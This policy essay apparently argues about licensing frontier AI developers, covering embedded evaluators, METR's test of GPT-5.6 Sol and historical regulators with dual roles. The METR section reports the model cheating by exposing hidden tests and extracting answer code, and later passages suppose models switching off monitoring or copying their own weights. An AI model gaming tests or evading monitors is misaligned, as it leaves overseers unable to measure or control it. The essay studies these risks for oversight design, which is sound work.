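OpenAI announced its programme with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people at OpenAI will investigate whether its models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.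 Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, so its role sounds closer to consulting than to auditing.

Altman had spoken of "employee-like access", but critics say evaluators get much less. They cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) reports that if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of organisations but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI presents the programme as support for its promises under the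 White House accord, which asks for less. Apollo did secure the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

Embedded evaluators can see how decisions are made, which an annual auditor has to reconstruct from documents. But they may be less impartial if they come to like the people they work with, or if their employer wants the company's next contract. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture, a consulting firm, to evaluate it, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. A licensing regulator could fix both problems by funding evaluators through a levy on every licensee, assigning them itself and setting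 their access in the licence.

A shortage of evaluators is harder to fix. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Even with only six for each company, 20 licensees would need 120 evaluators, more than three times the staff that the European Commission's model evaluation unit had when its powers took effect. The regulator would probably have to combine all three kinds of auditor. Private firms could check compute records and routine security, embedded evaluators could follow the riskiest training runs, and the regulator's own inspectors could repeat a sample of both groups' work. The regulator should still make all decisions about licences itself.

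### One model, three results

Better access doesn't guarantee a usable measurement, as METR found when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR measures a model's "50% time horizon". A horizon of ten hours means that the model succeeds on about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person ten hours, however long the model itself takes. METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

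GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. On one task, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that exposed the secret tests its answer had to pass. On another, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, but it also calculated the model's time horizon in two other ways.

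| How METR scored cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the test's reliable range |

How an evaluator scores cheating can greatly change a model's measured horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten 20-hour tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator excludes those attempts (three out of six) and 70% if cheating counts as success. The same ten attempts could therefore put its horizon below, at or above 20 hours. In METR's case, excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

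METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in capabilities and on other test scores OpenAI had shared. That conclusion may well be right, but a regulator would want to reproduce the scores before relying on them. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but it also warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

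### What a licence condition could rest on

Suppose a licence requires stronger containment for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under METR's usual scoring and covered under the other two. The regulator could choose one scoring rule in advance, but each has a flaw. If cheating counts as failure, a model that cheats more gets a lower score, so a licensee near the limit would have a reason not to stop the cheating. If cheating counts as success, the score credits the model with work it didn't do, although finding a hidden weakness in the test is itself an ability that a safety regulator should care about.

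A limit on the rate of cheating has similar problems. METR thinks that the rate can depend on the wording of the instructions, so the regulator would have to standardise them. More seriously, if the regulator punished every visible fault, licensees might end up training models to hide their faults better. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. It said it could become more worried if future models appeared to behave much better.

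A safer licence would require the licensee, when a test gives no reliable answer, to treat the model as if it had the highest capability that the evidence could not rule out. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this would mean applying the stronger containment until someone produced a valid test. Some harmless models would face expensive restrictions, but this would give their developers a good reason to help improve the tests.

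The regulator could also base the licence more on containment, which is easier to test than the model's full abilities. Auditors might secretly stage 100 attempts to get around a company's monitoring and count how many the company caught. Even if it caught all of them, the true rate of missed attempts could be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a model that made 100 attempts would succeed about three times on average. It might also try methods the auditors had not thought of, so they would need to make their staged attempts harder as models improved.

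## Why regulating and developing conflict

When the evidence is inconclusive, a licensing decision depends on the regulator's judgement, and applicants have less reason to trust that judgement if the regulator builds frontier models itself. *Taking control* (2023), a policy plan that includes MAGIC, would have the consortium develop advanced AI and help prevent anyone else from developing it illegally from the start. Combining these roles does little harm during the monopoly, when the consortium has no lawful rivals, but after conversion it would be regulating licensed developers that compete with it.

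In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) describe four model institutions, including one that might monitor compliance and a separate one that might develop frontier AI. They don't argue that these roles must stay separate, but none of the mergers they suggest combines a developer with a monitor.

### Five conflicts

The consortium might judge its own systems too leniently, even if everyone involved is honest. Suppose its laboratory tests a new model 200 times and twice catches it trying to switch off its monitoring. The designers blame a fault in the test. The reviewers have worked with them for years and have seen tests go wrong before, so they accept the explanation without the proof they would ask of a stranger.

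The regulator might also refuse or delay licenses for rivals. A company can appeal a refusal, but it has no refusal to appeal while the regulator keeps asking for more tests. If a model stays competitive for a year, three months of extra tests cost its developer about a quarter of the model's sales. Each request may look reasonable, which makes bad faith hard to prove.

The consortium could set standards that suit its own methods, either by accident or because it benefits. Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC to develop safer designs and to restrict training by today's "black-box" method, which produces models whose inner workings nobody understands. They admit that the safer designs have little empirical evidence behind them yet, and that the ones they list could not compete with black-box systems that had more compute. A standard against black-box training might be good safety policy, but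 it would also remove the competitors most likely to outperform the consortium's models.

Licence applications would give the consortium its rivals' secrets. Suppose a company's filing shows that an unusual mix of training data gives the same capability with a tenth of the usual compute. A reviewer who later advises the consortium's laboratory can't forget this, and even a hint about which experiments to try would be valuable. Applicants who expect such leaks will disclose as little as they can, which makes the safety review worse even if nobody misuses a filing.

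Finally, the consortium might hide failures that would discredit it as both developer and regulator. Suppose its laboratory discovers that its monitoring missed a model copying its own weights, and that the licensing standard recommends the same monitoring. Disclosing the failure would embarrass the laboratory and cast doubt on every licence that relied on the standard, but hiding it would leave every licensee that uses the method exposed to the same failure. A regulator without a laboratory may also want to hide a bad approval, but it wouldn't have its own product to protect.

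### A simple decision rule

Let B be the public benefit of a system, p the chance that it causes a disaster, and H the harm if it does. An impartial regulator approves the system if B - pH is above zero. Suppose the regulator also has revenue R at stake and gives it weight w. It would lose that revenue if a rival succeeded, so it approves a rival's system only if B - pH - wR is above zero. Its own system would earn that revenue, so it approves that system if B - pH + wR is above zero.

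Suppose B = 10, H = 500 and wR = 6. wR would be 6 if, for instance, 60 units of revenue were at stake and the regulator gave each one a tenth of the weight it gives a unit of public benefit.

| System | p | Impartial regulator | Regulator with revenue at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's | 0.01 | 10 - 5 = 5, approves | 10 - 5 - 6 = -1, refuses |
| Its own | 0.03 | 10 - 15 = -5, refuses | 10 - 15 + 6 = 1, approves |

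The regulator with revenue at stake refuses the rival's safer system and approves its own, which is three times as likely to cause a disaster. An impartial regulator would accept any system with a risk below 2%. This one accepts rivals' systems only below 0.8% but its own up to 3.2%, a limit four times as high. Raising H tenfold would cut all these limits to a tenth but leave the ratio at four, so a regulator that agreed the technology was more dangerous would be no more impartial.

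Nobody would write wR into a decision, but it can affect the estimate of p. If the evidence on the consortium's own system fits any risk between 1% and 4%, a reviewer who settles on 1.5% gets 10 - 7.5 = 2.5 and can approve the system under the impartial rule. *The Internal Organization of Government* (Tirole, 1993) traces the capture of officials by interest groups to this kind of discretion, which officials have because they know more than the politicians above them. A consortium that had run every frontier project in the world would know far more than its member states.

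The rule leaves out the regulator's own losses from a disaster. If the regulator gave its revenue a weighted value of 100, and a failure of its own system would destroy that revenue, a 3% risk of failure would subtract another 3 from the score. The score would fall from 1 to -2. Fear of ruin can therefore restrain a developer that regulates itself, but the harm to everyone else could be much larger than everything the developer has to lose.

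### Officials with more than one mission

Economists have also studied officials whose pay hardly depends on results and who work mainly for promotion or a better job elsewhere. In one of Tirole's examples, an official's performance is x = θe, where θ is talent and e is effort. Employers see only x, so they estimate talent by dividing performance by the effort they expect. If they expect no effort on a task, they learn nothing about talent from the result, so the official has no reason to try and their expectation proves correct.

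This matters when researchers could either build models or review licence applications. Suppose a talented researcher has a 90% chance of a visible success if she does only one of these jobs, and a 60% chance in each if she splits her time, while an untalented researcher fails at both. If one success is enough to prove talent, the talented researcher should specialise, because splitting her time gives her only an 84% chance of at least one. If employers expected success in both jobs, she should split her time, because she would have a 36% chance of succeeding in both and no chance if she specialised.

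In *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II* (1999), Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole find that pursuing several missions weakens officials' incentives. The problem is worse when outsiders are unsure which missions an agency is pursuing. A newly converted consortium could easily be in that position, with some staff still building models, others reviewing applications, and member states unsure which work its leaders value.

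The theory assumes that officials care about their future careers and that outsiders can judge their talent by results. The first assumption seems safe for AI researchers. The second holds much better for building than for reviewing, because outsiders can see a capable model but not a disaster that a careful reviewer prevented. Ambitious staff would therefore tend to prefer the laboratory. MAGIC's non-compete clauses might reduce this problem, since researchers who can't join another developer depend more on promotion inside the consortium, and its leaders could choose to reward good reviews.

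### Goals that are hard to measure

*Too Many Things to Do* (Biber 2009), a legal study of American federal agencies, argues that agencies neglect goals that are hard to measure if those goals conflict with more measurable ones. This can happen even when an agency wants what Congress wants and no interest group has captured it. Congress can't be sure of the agency's intentions, so it rewards the results it can measure, and the agency concentrates on those.

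Safety is hard to measure. The UK's AI Security Institute has documented capabilities that exceed its evaluators' expertise, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). The consortium's member states could far more easily track new models, benchmark scores and scientific discoveries.

It is less clear that regulating conflicts with developing. On Biber's account, the answer depends on whether more effort on one task makes the other harder or easier. Ho and colleagues suggest that safety research may be best done close to frontier development, because researchers there understand the systems they are trying to make safe. If so, building models would help a regulator. But even if the tasks help each other most of the time, they can conflict when a decision matters most. When a worrying test result arrives a week before a launch, the laboratory will want to launch, while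 the regulator should want another month of tests.

Biber also simplifies by assuming that an agency answers only to Congress. The consortium would answer to many governments, some hoping for income from its models and others mainly afraid of them. Their disagreement might protect safety or let the consortium's managers play one group off against the other.

Without its laboratory, the regulator would still have more than one goal. The US Food and Drug Administration doesn't make medicines, but it must keep unsafe drugs off the market and approve good ones quickly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* deliberately gives its proposed agency two similar goals, increasing the benefits of frontier AI and keeping it safe. Such an agency must still balance benefit against harm, but it doesn't have to compare its own product with an applicant's.

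### Would splitting the regulator help?

Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, argue that dividing tasks and monitoring tools among several regulators makes capture harder. For example, if one office checked compute records and another tested models, a licensee would have to win over both to hide a dangerous training run. Their model assumes that regulators act in their own interest and may make secret deals with the company they regulate. The result also depends on what the regulators offer, and holds when the model limits them to "safe" offers, which the company would accept whatever its private circumstances.

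This fits a regulator overseeing private licensees much better than a consortium judging its own laboratory. The consortium's reviewers and developers would share a budget and a director, so the laboratory wouldn't need to offer anyone a deal. Two review offices under that director might both give in to the same pressure.

A related model fits the hidden-failure problem better. In *The Public Management of Risk*, Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010) compare having one monitor both before and after an accident with having a separate monitor for each stage. They find that separate monitors make an investigation after the accident more likely and help prevent capture. With separate monitors, the people who approved a licensed AI model would not be the ones investigating if it escaped.

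In the model in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators* (Martimort, 1999), however, having two regulators reduces efficiency as well as the extra profit that a company makes from knowing more than they do. In AI, this might mean that useful training runs go ahead on a smaller scale or not at all. All three results come from mathematical models, so they are more useful for identifying what could go wrong than for estimating how often it does.

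### The case for one body

In *Structured to Fail?*, Carrigan describes how supporters of the Federal Reserve's role in supervising banks argued that supervision gave the Fed information it needed for monetary policy and emergency lending. Opponents pointed to large banks that had failed under its supervision. Carrigan concludes that keeping regulation together with other tasks can sometimes be better than separating them.

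A consortium could also argue that what it learns from developing AGI would help it regulate. If its laboratory found that a common training method made models deceptive, its inspectors could start checking licensees the same day. A separate agency might have to wait for a report and then decide who should act. But if the consortium's own products depended on the method, it would also have a reason to keep the finding quiet.

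Having its own experts might also protect the consortium from capture by the industry. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) warns that regulators often need expertise from private companies at the frontier, which can bias rules in the industry's favour. The UK institute depends on companies in this way. According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), developers trust it enough to let it test models before deployment, but the close relationship risks capture and reduces the appetite for tougher enforcement. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* adds that the institute can't block a deployment and that developers can stop cooperating at any time. A consortium with a laboratory and legal powers would need less goodwill from companies, so it would be less likely to favour the industry as a whole, although it would be more likely to favour itself.

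The third argument is that building AI could offset a regulator's tendency to refuse too much. In the earlier example, a regulator that gave harm three times its proper weight would refuse anything with a risk above about 0.7%, which is even stricter than the biased consortium is with its rivals. A body that also builds AI would better understand what is lost when a system is refused. But it would care most about that loss when the system was its own, and impartial licensing requires it to care just as much when the system is a rival's.

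*Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) helps to narrow down which combinations are harmful. It found that US federal agencies with more programmes performed worse, apparently in large part because they had to take conflicting stances towards the same people or organisations. A consortium that sold its technology to a company it also audited would face this conflict, because it would want to keep the company as a customer but have to be ready to shut it down. Doing safety research and sharing the results with its inspectors would create much less conflict.

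### If the developer earns no revenue

Member states could forbid the consortium from selling anything, but its laboratory would still want prestige and a budget, and a rival's success would make both harder to defend. If these motives were worth 2 in the decision rule instead of the earlier 6, the regulator would approve the rival's system with a 1% risk (10 - 5 - 2 = 3) and refuse its own system with a 3% risk (10 - 15 + 2 = -3), avoiding both earlier mistakes. But it would still accept risks of up to 2.4% from its own systems and only 1.6% from rivals' systems.

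| Conflict | What happens without revenue |
|---|---|
| Lenient review of its own systems | Remains, because a refusal still costs the laboratory prestige and perhaps funding |
| Refusing or delaying rivals | Weakens, because there are no sales to protect |
| Standards that fit its own methods | Mostly remains, because staff have built their careers on those methods |
| Use of confidential filings | Copying for profit disappears, but the laboratory could still use filings to catch up |
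| Hiding failures | Remains, because a failure discredits the laboratory and the regulator whether or not it costs sales |

Evidence from environmental law supports the idea that leniency doesn't need a profit motive. Konisky and Teodoro (2016) found that public facilities broke American clean air and drinking water laws more often than private ones and were less likely to be penalized. Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) reports that public power plants and hospitals were 9% more likely than private ones to be out of compliance and 20% more likely to have committed high-priority violations. Public water utilities had 14% more health violations. Konisky and Teodoro attribute this partly to the political harm a regulator can suffer for punishing a fellow agency.

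These regulators and facilities were separate organisations, so a consortium might find it even harder to punish its own laboratory. But Earnhart and Jacobson suggest in *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ* that managers of public facilities may, for reasons other than money, respond more strongly to regulators, and that some violations result from forces outside the managers' control. A publicly funded laboratory might therefore take its own safety rules more seriously than a company would, and still escape punishment when it broke them.

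National interest would also remain. Hausenloy and colleagues expect MAGIC's general-purpose systems eventually to create enormous economic value, which member states would share. Even with no revenue of its own, the consortium would still answer to governments with a great deal to gain from its models. Some of those governments would also have companies applying for licences and, even if the laboratory closed, would want their own companies' applications approved and foreign competitors' applications held back.

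## Agencies that have held both roles

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) once made much the same change that an AI consortium would have to make to become a regulator. From 1946 it ran a virtual government monopoly over nuclear technology, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Formative Years of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-62*. In 1954 Congress opened the field to private companies and told the AEC to both encourage and license them. Unlike INTELSAT, whose engineers left with its satellites, the AEC kept its laboratories and staff, and it went on developing reactors while licensing those of private companies.

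### Who controlled nuclear safety research

The five commissioners of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had the final say over both developing and licensing reactors. Below them, the AEC tried to keep the two jobs apart. In 1961 it removed the licensing staff from the general manager's office and had them report directly to the commissioners. Two years later it moved them to a different town. But research on reactor safety stayed with the division that developed reactors, so the licensing staff depended on the developers for experiments.

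This mattered when doubts arose about emergency cooling. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. If a pipe breaks and the core loses its cooling water, an emergency system has to flood it again within about a minute, or the fuel may melt. Engineers had designed these systems almost entirely from simplified computer calculations. In late 1970 the AEC tested a small model in Idaho, and the escaping steam swept the emergency water out through the break. The model was too crude to prove that a real system would fail, but the result cast doubt on the calculations used to design all of them.

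*Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, a 1970s account that is sympathetic to the AEC's critics and went online in 2019, describes what the AEC did next. Utilities had invested tens of billions of dollars in reactors, and each month's delay cost them millions. A task force wrote interim criteria for emergency cooling in a few weeks, and the commissioners issued them in June 1971. Every reactor running or awaiting a licence could meet them. In the same month, the AEC cancelled experiments at its Oak Ridge laboratory in which fuel rods had swollen and burst at temperatures hundreds of degrees below the peak that the criteria allowed. Oak Ridge's head of nuclear safety research protested that "no one really knows what will happen in a reactor core" after an accident that required emergency cooling.

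The Union of Concerned Scientists, a small group based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, challenged the criteria. When three of its members visited Oak Ridge that November, they found that the AEC's own scientists largely shared their doubts. The disagreement inside the AEC's laboratories came out at public hearings it held between January 1972 and July 1973. Two weeks into the hearings, the AEC's outside advisers reminded its chairman that they had already asked for more safety research in several reports (Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, *Report on Water Reactor Safety Research*, 1972). Articles in *Science* carried more serious allegations that the development division had diverted safety money to a new type of reactor and forbidden its safety researchers to speak directly to the licensing staff.

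In 1973 a new chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, took safety research away from that division. In December, three years after the Idaho tests, the AEC replaced the interim criteria with stricter ones, which lowered the permitted peak temperature of the fuel's metal casing from 2,300°F to 2,200°F.

The cancelled experiments are good evidence that a developer can weaken a regulator by choosing which questions to study, without changing any licensing decision. They are much weaker evidence that the reactors were unsafe. Larger tests from the late 1970s onwards generally found that emergency cooling worked better than the official calculations had predicted. In 1975 a federal appeals court also upheld the AEC's refusal to shut down twenty plants or reduce their power (Environmental Law Reporter, *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 1975), although the judges were deciding whether the refusal was reasonable,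 not whether the cooling would work. The AEC may have been roughly right about the engineering but lost the public's trust because nobody outside the agency could tell whether it was right.

### What the 1974 split changed

By 1974 supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that the AEC should not keep both jobs, according to a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In the *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*, Congress declared that separating licensing from the AEC's other work was in the public interest. The NRC took over licensing on 19 January 1975. Development went to a new energy research agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The NRC also got its own research office, although it has always bought much of its research from outside laboratories.

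So the split ended the developers' control over safety research, but it changed attitudes less, at least at first, since many of the NRC's staff came from the AEC. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission concluded that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC. Because the new agency started with the AEC's reactors, rules and people, we can't learn much about what the split itself achieved from later accidents or improvements.

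Since 2025 the NRC has lost some of its independence from the White House. That February, President Trump ordered independent agencies, including the NRC, to submit their significant rules for White House review. In May he ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to weigh the economic and security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety. In the same order he told it to cut to the legal minimum the advisory committee that had once pressed the AEC for more safety research. He separately ordered the Department of Energy, which inherited the AEC's development work, to authorise some test reactors itself. In June he dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson, who said he had been given no cause.

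Supporters of these orders think the NRC had become far too slow, and they may have a point, since a regulator without a development role can easily refuse too much. But the orders restored a promotional goal to nuclear regulation half a century after Congress removed it. An AI consortium that closed its laboratory to become a regulator would still be exposed to the same pressure from member states that wanted faster development.

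### A licensing body with a mining arm it has never used

The International Seabed Authority approached the dual role from the other direction. It is a treaty body that licenses mining on the ocean floor beyond any country's jurisdiction, and the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea also gave it a mining company, called the Enterprise. This makes it the nearest international parallel to a consortium that licenses companies and keeps its own laboratory. (Governments never adopted the 1946 plan for an atomic development authority.)

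The Enterprise was supposed to get its mine sites from its future competitors. A company that wants to explore for nodules (metal-rich lumps on the seabed) must normally find an area big enough for two mines, divide it into two parts of equal estimated value, and hand over its survey data on both. The Authority gives the company one part and reserves the other for the Enterprise or for developing countries. Since the company doesn't know which part it will get, it has reason to divide the area fairly. It also has to pay to survey the part that a rival may later mine.

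Under the original convention, states would have financed the Enterprise's first mine, and companies could have been made to sell it their technology. The United States and several other industrial countries refused to join on those terms. An agreement in 1994 removed both advantages and added further limits:

- The Authority's secretariat carries out the Enterprise's preparatory work until the Authority's Council lets the Enterprise operate independently. The Council must consider this when it approves someone else's mining plan or receives a proposal for a joint venture with the Enterprise.
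- The Enterprise has to begin with joint ventures, and it must meet the same obligations as any other contractor.
- A company that gave up a reserved area gets the first chance to join the Enterprise in mining it.

Governments still disagree about whether to activate the Enterprise. African governments in particular want it ready before commercial mining starts, so that private companies don't take the best opportunities first. Others object to paying for a mining company when nobody is mining and the mining rules are unfinished. The Council ended its July 2025 session without adopting those rules. The Authority has created the post of interim director-general for the Enterprise, so that someone other than the secretariat can represent the Enterprise's interests while governments negotiate.

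Private companies have moved into reserved areas by finding a developing country to sponsor them. Nauru, for example, sponsors a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company. In April 2025, The Metals Company applied to the United States, which has never joined the convention, for permission to mine.

The Enterprise has never competed with a licensee, so there is no evidence of whether the Authority would have favoured it. But the case shows that companies and their governments can strongly resist a regulator's operating arm before it has done anything. They accepted the Enterprise only after taking away most of what would have made it a serious competitor. An AI consortium's laboratory would start with the best models in the world, so future licensees would have even more reason to want limits on it.

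### The Federal Reserve's payment services

The US Federal Reserve has supervised banks and moved money between them for more than a century, which shows that holding both roles does not always end in a split. Some of the largest banks the Fed supervises own The Clearing House, a company whose payment systems compete with the Fed's.

One reason the Fed's dual role has lasted is that the Monetary Control Act of 1980 requires it to charge for its payment services and, over the long run, to recover their full cost. That cost includes the taxes a private company would pay and the profit its investors would expect, though the Fed has neither expense. Suppose a service costs $90 million a year to run and ties up $50 million of capital. A private company that paid 20% tax and needed a 10% return after tax would have to earn 12.5% before tax, or $6.25 million. If the Fed's fees covered only its own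 $90 million in costs, it could undercut an equally efficient private rival, so the fees should bring in $96.25 million.

The rule came under strain when the Fed decided to build FedNow, an instant payment service that opened in 2023. The Clearing House had already launched one in 2017. The Fed normally gives established services ten years to recover their costs, but it expected FedNow to take longer, and a private company could rarely carry losses for so long. Randal Quarles, the Fed governor in charge of bank supervision, voted against the project in 2019 because he thought private alternatives were good enough. Many small banks supported FedNow because they didn't want to depend on a system owned by their largest competitors.

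Critics also commonly object that the Fed estimates its own costs. In 2016, Congress's auditors recommended that it do more to check the accuracy of those estimates, although they also found that its competition with private providers benefited customers. Another common criticism is that The Clearing House's instant payments depend on money held in an account at the New York Fed, so the company relies on a body that is both its rival and its owners' supervisor.

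The complaints are mostly about prices and incentives, rather than proven cases of the Fed using a bank examination to hurt a competitor. The cost-recovery rule probably helped keep the dispute to prices, but payment services are also easy for outsiders to monitor, because they can compare fees and will notice when a transfer fails. A similar rule would stop an AI consortium from using public money to sell its models below cost, but it wouldn't stop a reviewer from being too lenient with the consortium's own safety case, because the accounts wouldn't show it.

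### The offshore oil regulator

The Minerals Management Service (MMS) had a conflict of interest because it regulated the safety of oil companies while also leasing them the seabed and collecting the government's share of their revenue. It never drilled wells itself. The US Interior Department created it in 1982 to fix problems with an earlier division of labour, in which one agency handled leasing and another, a scientific agency, evaluated and regulated the sites. The two had coordinated badly, and the scientific agency had neglected revenue collection, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

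In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people and released millions of barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. E&E News' *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge* reports that reviews by the department and by an independent commission called for "fundamental" reforms, including separating safety enforcement from lease sales. MMS already had a bad reputation. In 2008 the department's inspector general had reported that employees accepted gifts from energy companies and used drugs and had sex with the companies' staff (Associated Press, 2026). Much of that misconduct took place in an office that sold oil the government had accepted instead of cash, so it is better evidence about revenue collection than about safety inspection. By late 2011 the department had divided MMS into three bodies, for leasing, safety and revenue.

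Carrigan doubts that MMS's structure explains its failures. The revenue staff worked mostly in Colorado, more than a thousand miles from the Gulf, and had so little contact with the offshore staff that they sometimes didn't receive corrected production reports. Leasing and safety were much closer together, and he accepts that one could crowd out the other, but he argues that politicians decided which one would. Safety regulation was a main subject of more than 20 congressional hearings in MMS's first 13 years and of only one in the next 15. From 1996 to 2009, the leasing programme's budget grew by almost $5 million more than the regulatory programme's, after years in which regulation had done better. In 2006 Congress told MMS to try to lease almost six million more acres within a year.

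This evidence is persuasive, but it doesn't rule out that the agency's structure was partly to blame. Carrigan himself suggests that politicians may find an agency with several missions easier to steer, because they can shift its focus between missions without threatening its existence. If a separate safety agency's budget had been shrinking, its director would at least have had no other mission to put ahead of opposing the cuts.

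The Interior Department partly reversed the split on 10 July 2026, when its *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* put leasing and safety back into one bureau and left revenue collection separate. The department argued that the two bureaus had duplicated each other's management and computer systems, that the safety rules adopted since 2010 remained in force, and that reviews of the disaster had mainly blamed the companies. It did not mention that reviewers had also recommended the separation. Democrats and environmental groups objected that the merger undid a central reform, as Stevenson (2026) reported in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*. On Carrigan's analysis, the department has reunited the two functions most likely to conflict and kept apart the two that interfered with each other least.

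Nobody can say with much confidence what the 15 years of separation achieved. During the same period, the department introduced stricter standards for well control and blowout preventers, increased its inspection capacity and added outside verification, and any of these could account for an improvement in safety. The merger will be just as hard to judge, because the administration has also proposed cutting the two bureaus' combined staff by 20%, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, and a later decline in safety might come from having fewer inspectors.

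### Carrigan's comparison of 144 agencies

Single cases like these are hard to learn from because people mostly study the agencies that failed. Carrigan tried to avoid this problem in the 2012 dissertation behind his 2017 book by comparing 144 US federal agencies, whether or not they had been in the news. From 2002 to 2008, White House budget officials scored about a thousand government programmes on how well they met their goals. Carrigan matched each programme to the agency that ran it and averaged each agency's scores, giving larger programmes more weight. He then added results from a survey that asked staff whether they knew how their work related to their agency's goals.

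| Type of agency | Number | Average score out of 100 | Staff who strongly agreed that they knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation only | 11 | 63.3 | 31.9% |
| No regulation | 95 | 56.2 | 32.3% |
| Both | 38 | 47.9 | 29.1% |

Agencies with both kinds of work scored about 24% lower than pure regulators. The figure is 32% in a Cato Institute review, apparently because the reviewer divided the gap by the lower score. The gap between these agencies and all others was about 9 points, and it stayed about that size after Carrigan allowed for funding and for differences between government departments.

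In agencies that combined regulation with another mission, Carrigan found that regulatory programmes averaged 49.0 and the rest 48.2. Both kinds of work suffered about equally, which doesn't support the usual explanation that these agencies neglect regulation in favour of their other mission. Staff uncertainty about goals explained part of their weaker performance, but not most of it. If the same pattern held for a converted consortium, its laboratory work and its licensing might both get worse.

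There are good reasons to treat these numbers with caution. The scores came from officials of the George W. Bush administration, and agencies with a more conservative outlook did noticeably better. Only 11 agencies had no role besides regulation. Agencies with both roles may also have had harder jobs, in which case splitting them would not raise their scores. Carrigan counted any regulator that also ran a non-regulatory programme, such as a grant scheme, as having both roles, which is a much milder combination than licensing your own competitors.

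Carrigan argues for sometimes keeping such agencies whole, partly because they can adjust faster when circumstances change. Suppose a body has 50 people building models and 50 reviewing applications, and the number of applications doubles while the building work is going well. A single body can move 20 builders to reviewing the next day, while two separate agencies would have to wait for politicians to change their budgets. But staff in a combined body may not know which goal the politicians who oversee them care about more, so they hedge between the two.

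In Carrigan's mathematical model, whether to combine two goals in one agency depends on how outside events affect them. If events usually help or hurt both goals together, combining them does little good or harm. Being able to move people between the goals is most valuable when events affect them in unrelated ways. The case for splitting the agency is strongest when events that help one goal tend to hurt the other, because moving people is then less useful and confusion about priorities does more harm.

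AI development probably fits the last description fairly often. A training method that suddenly made AI systems much more capable would be a triumph for the laboratory but would leave the licensing staff with safety tests designed for weaker systems. Some events, such as the theft of an AI system's weights, would hurt both sides, and Carrigan's model doesn't estimate how common each kind of event would be. But a safety regulator most needs to handle sudden jumps in capability well, and by Carrigan's reasoning these jumps count against keeping the laboratory and the regulator together.

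## How telecom reform separated operators from regulators

Telecommunications has far more examples of splitting a regulator from an operator than nuclear power or offshore oil. Only 12 countries had a national telecom regulator in 1990, but 101 had one by the end of 2000, according to the ITU. Most took over work from the telephone monopoly or the ministry that ran it. Countries reformed at different times and in different orders, so economists can compare the results, which is hardly possible with a single agency such as the AEC.

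### A monopoly that regulated itself

For much of the twentieth century, most countries left telephones, electricity, gas and railways to integrated state monopolies, according to Kessides (2005) in *Infrastructure Privatization and Regulation*. *Telecommunications Reform and Performance*, by Estache, Goicoechea and Manacorda, reports that the typical telephone monopoly before the 1990s had no independent regulator and often regulated itself, or else the government regulated it.

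In many countries, a post and telephone administration ran the network, set its prices and decided which telephones customers could plug in. It usually sold or rented out telephones itself. If a company wanted to offer a competing service, the administration either decided whether to allow it or advised the minister who did. A respectable argument for this was that a badly made telephone could send a dangerous voltage down the line and injure an engineer, and the people running the network understood it best. A converted AI consortium could make much the same argument for licensing its rivals.

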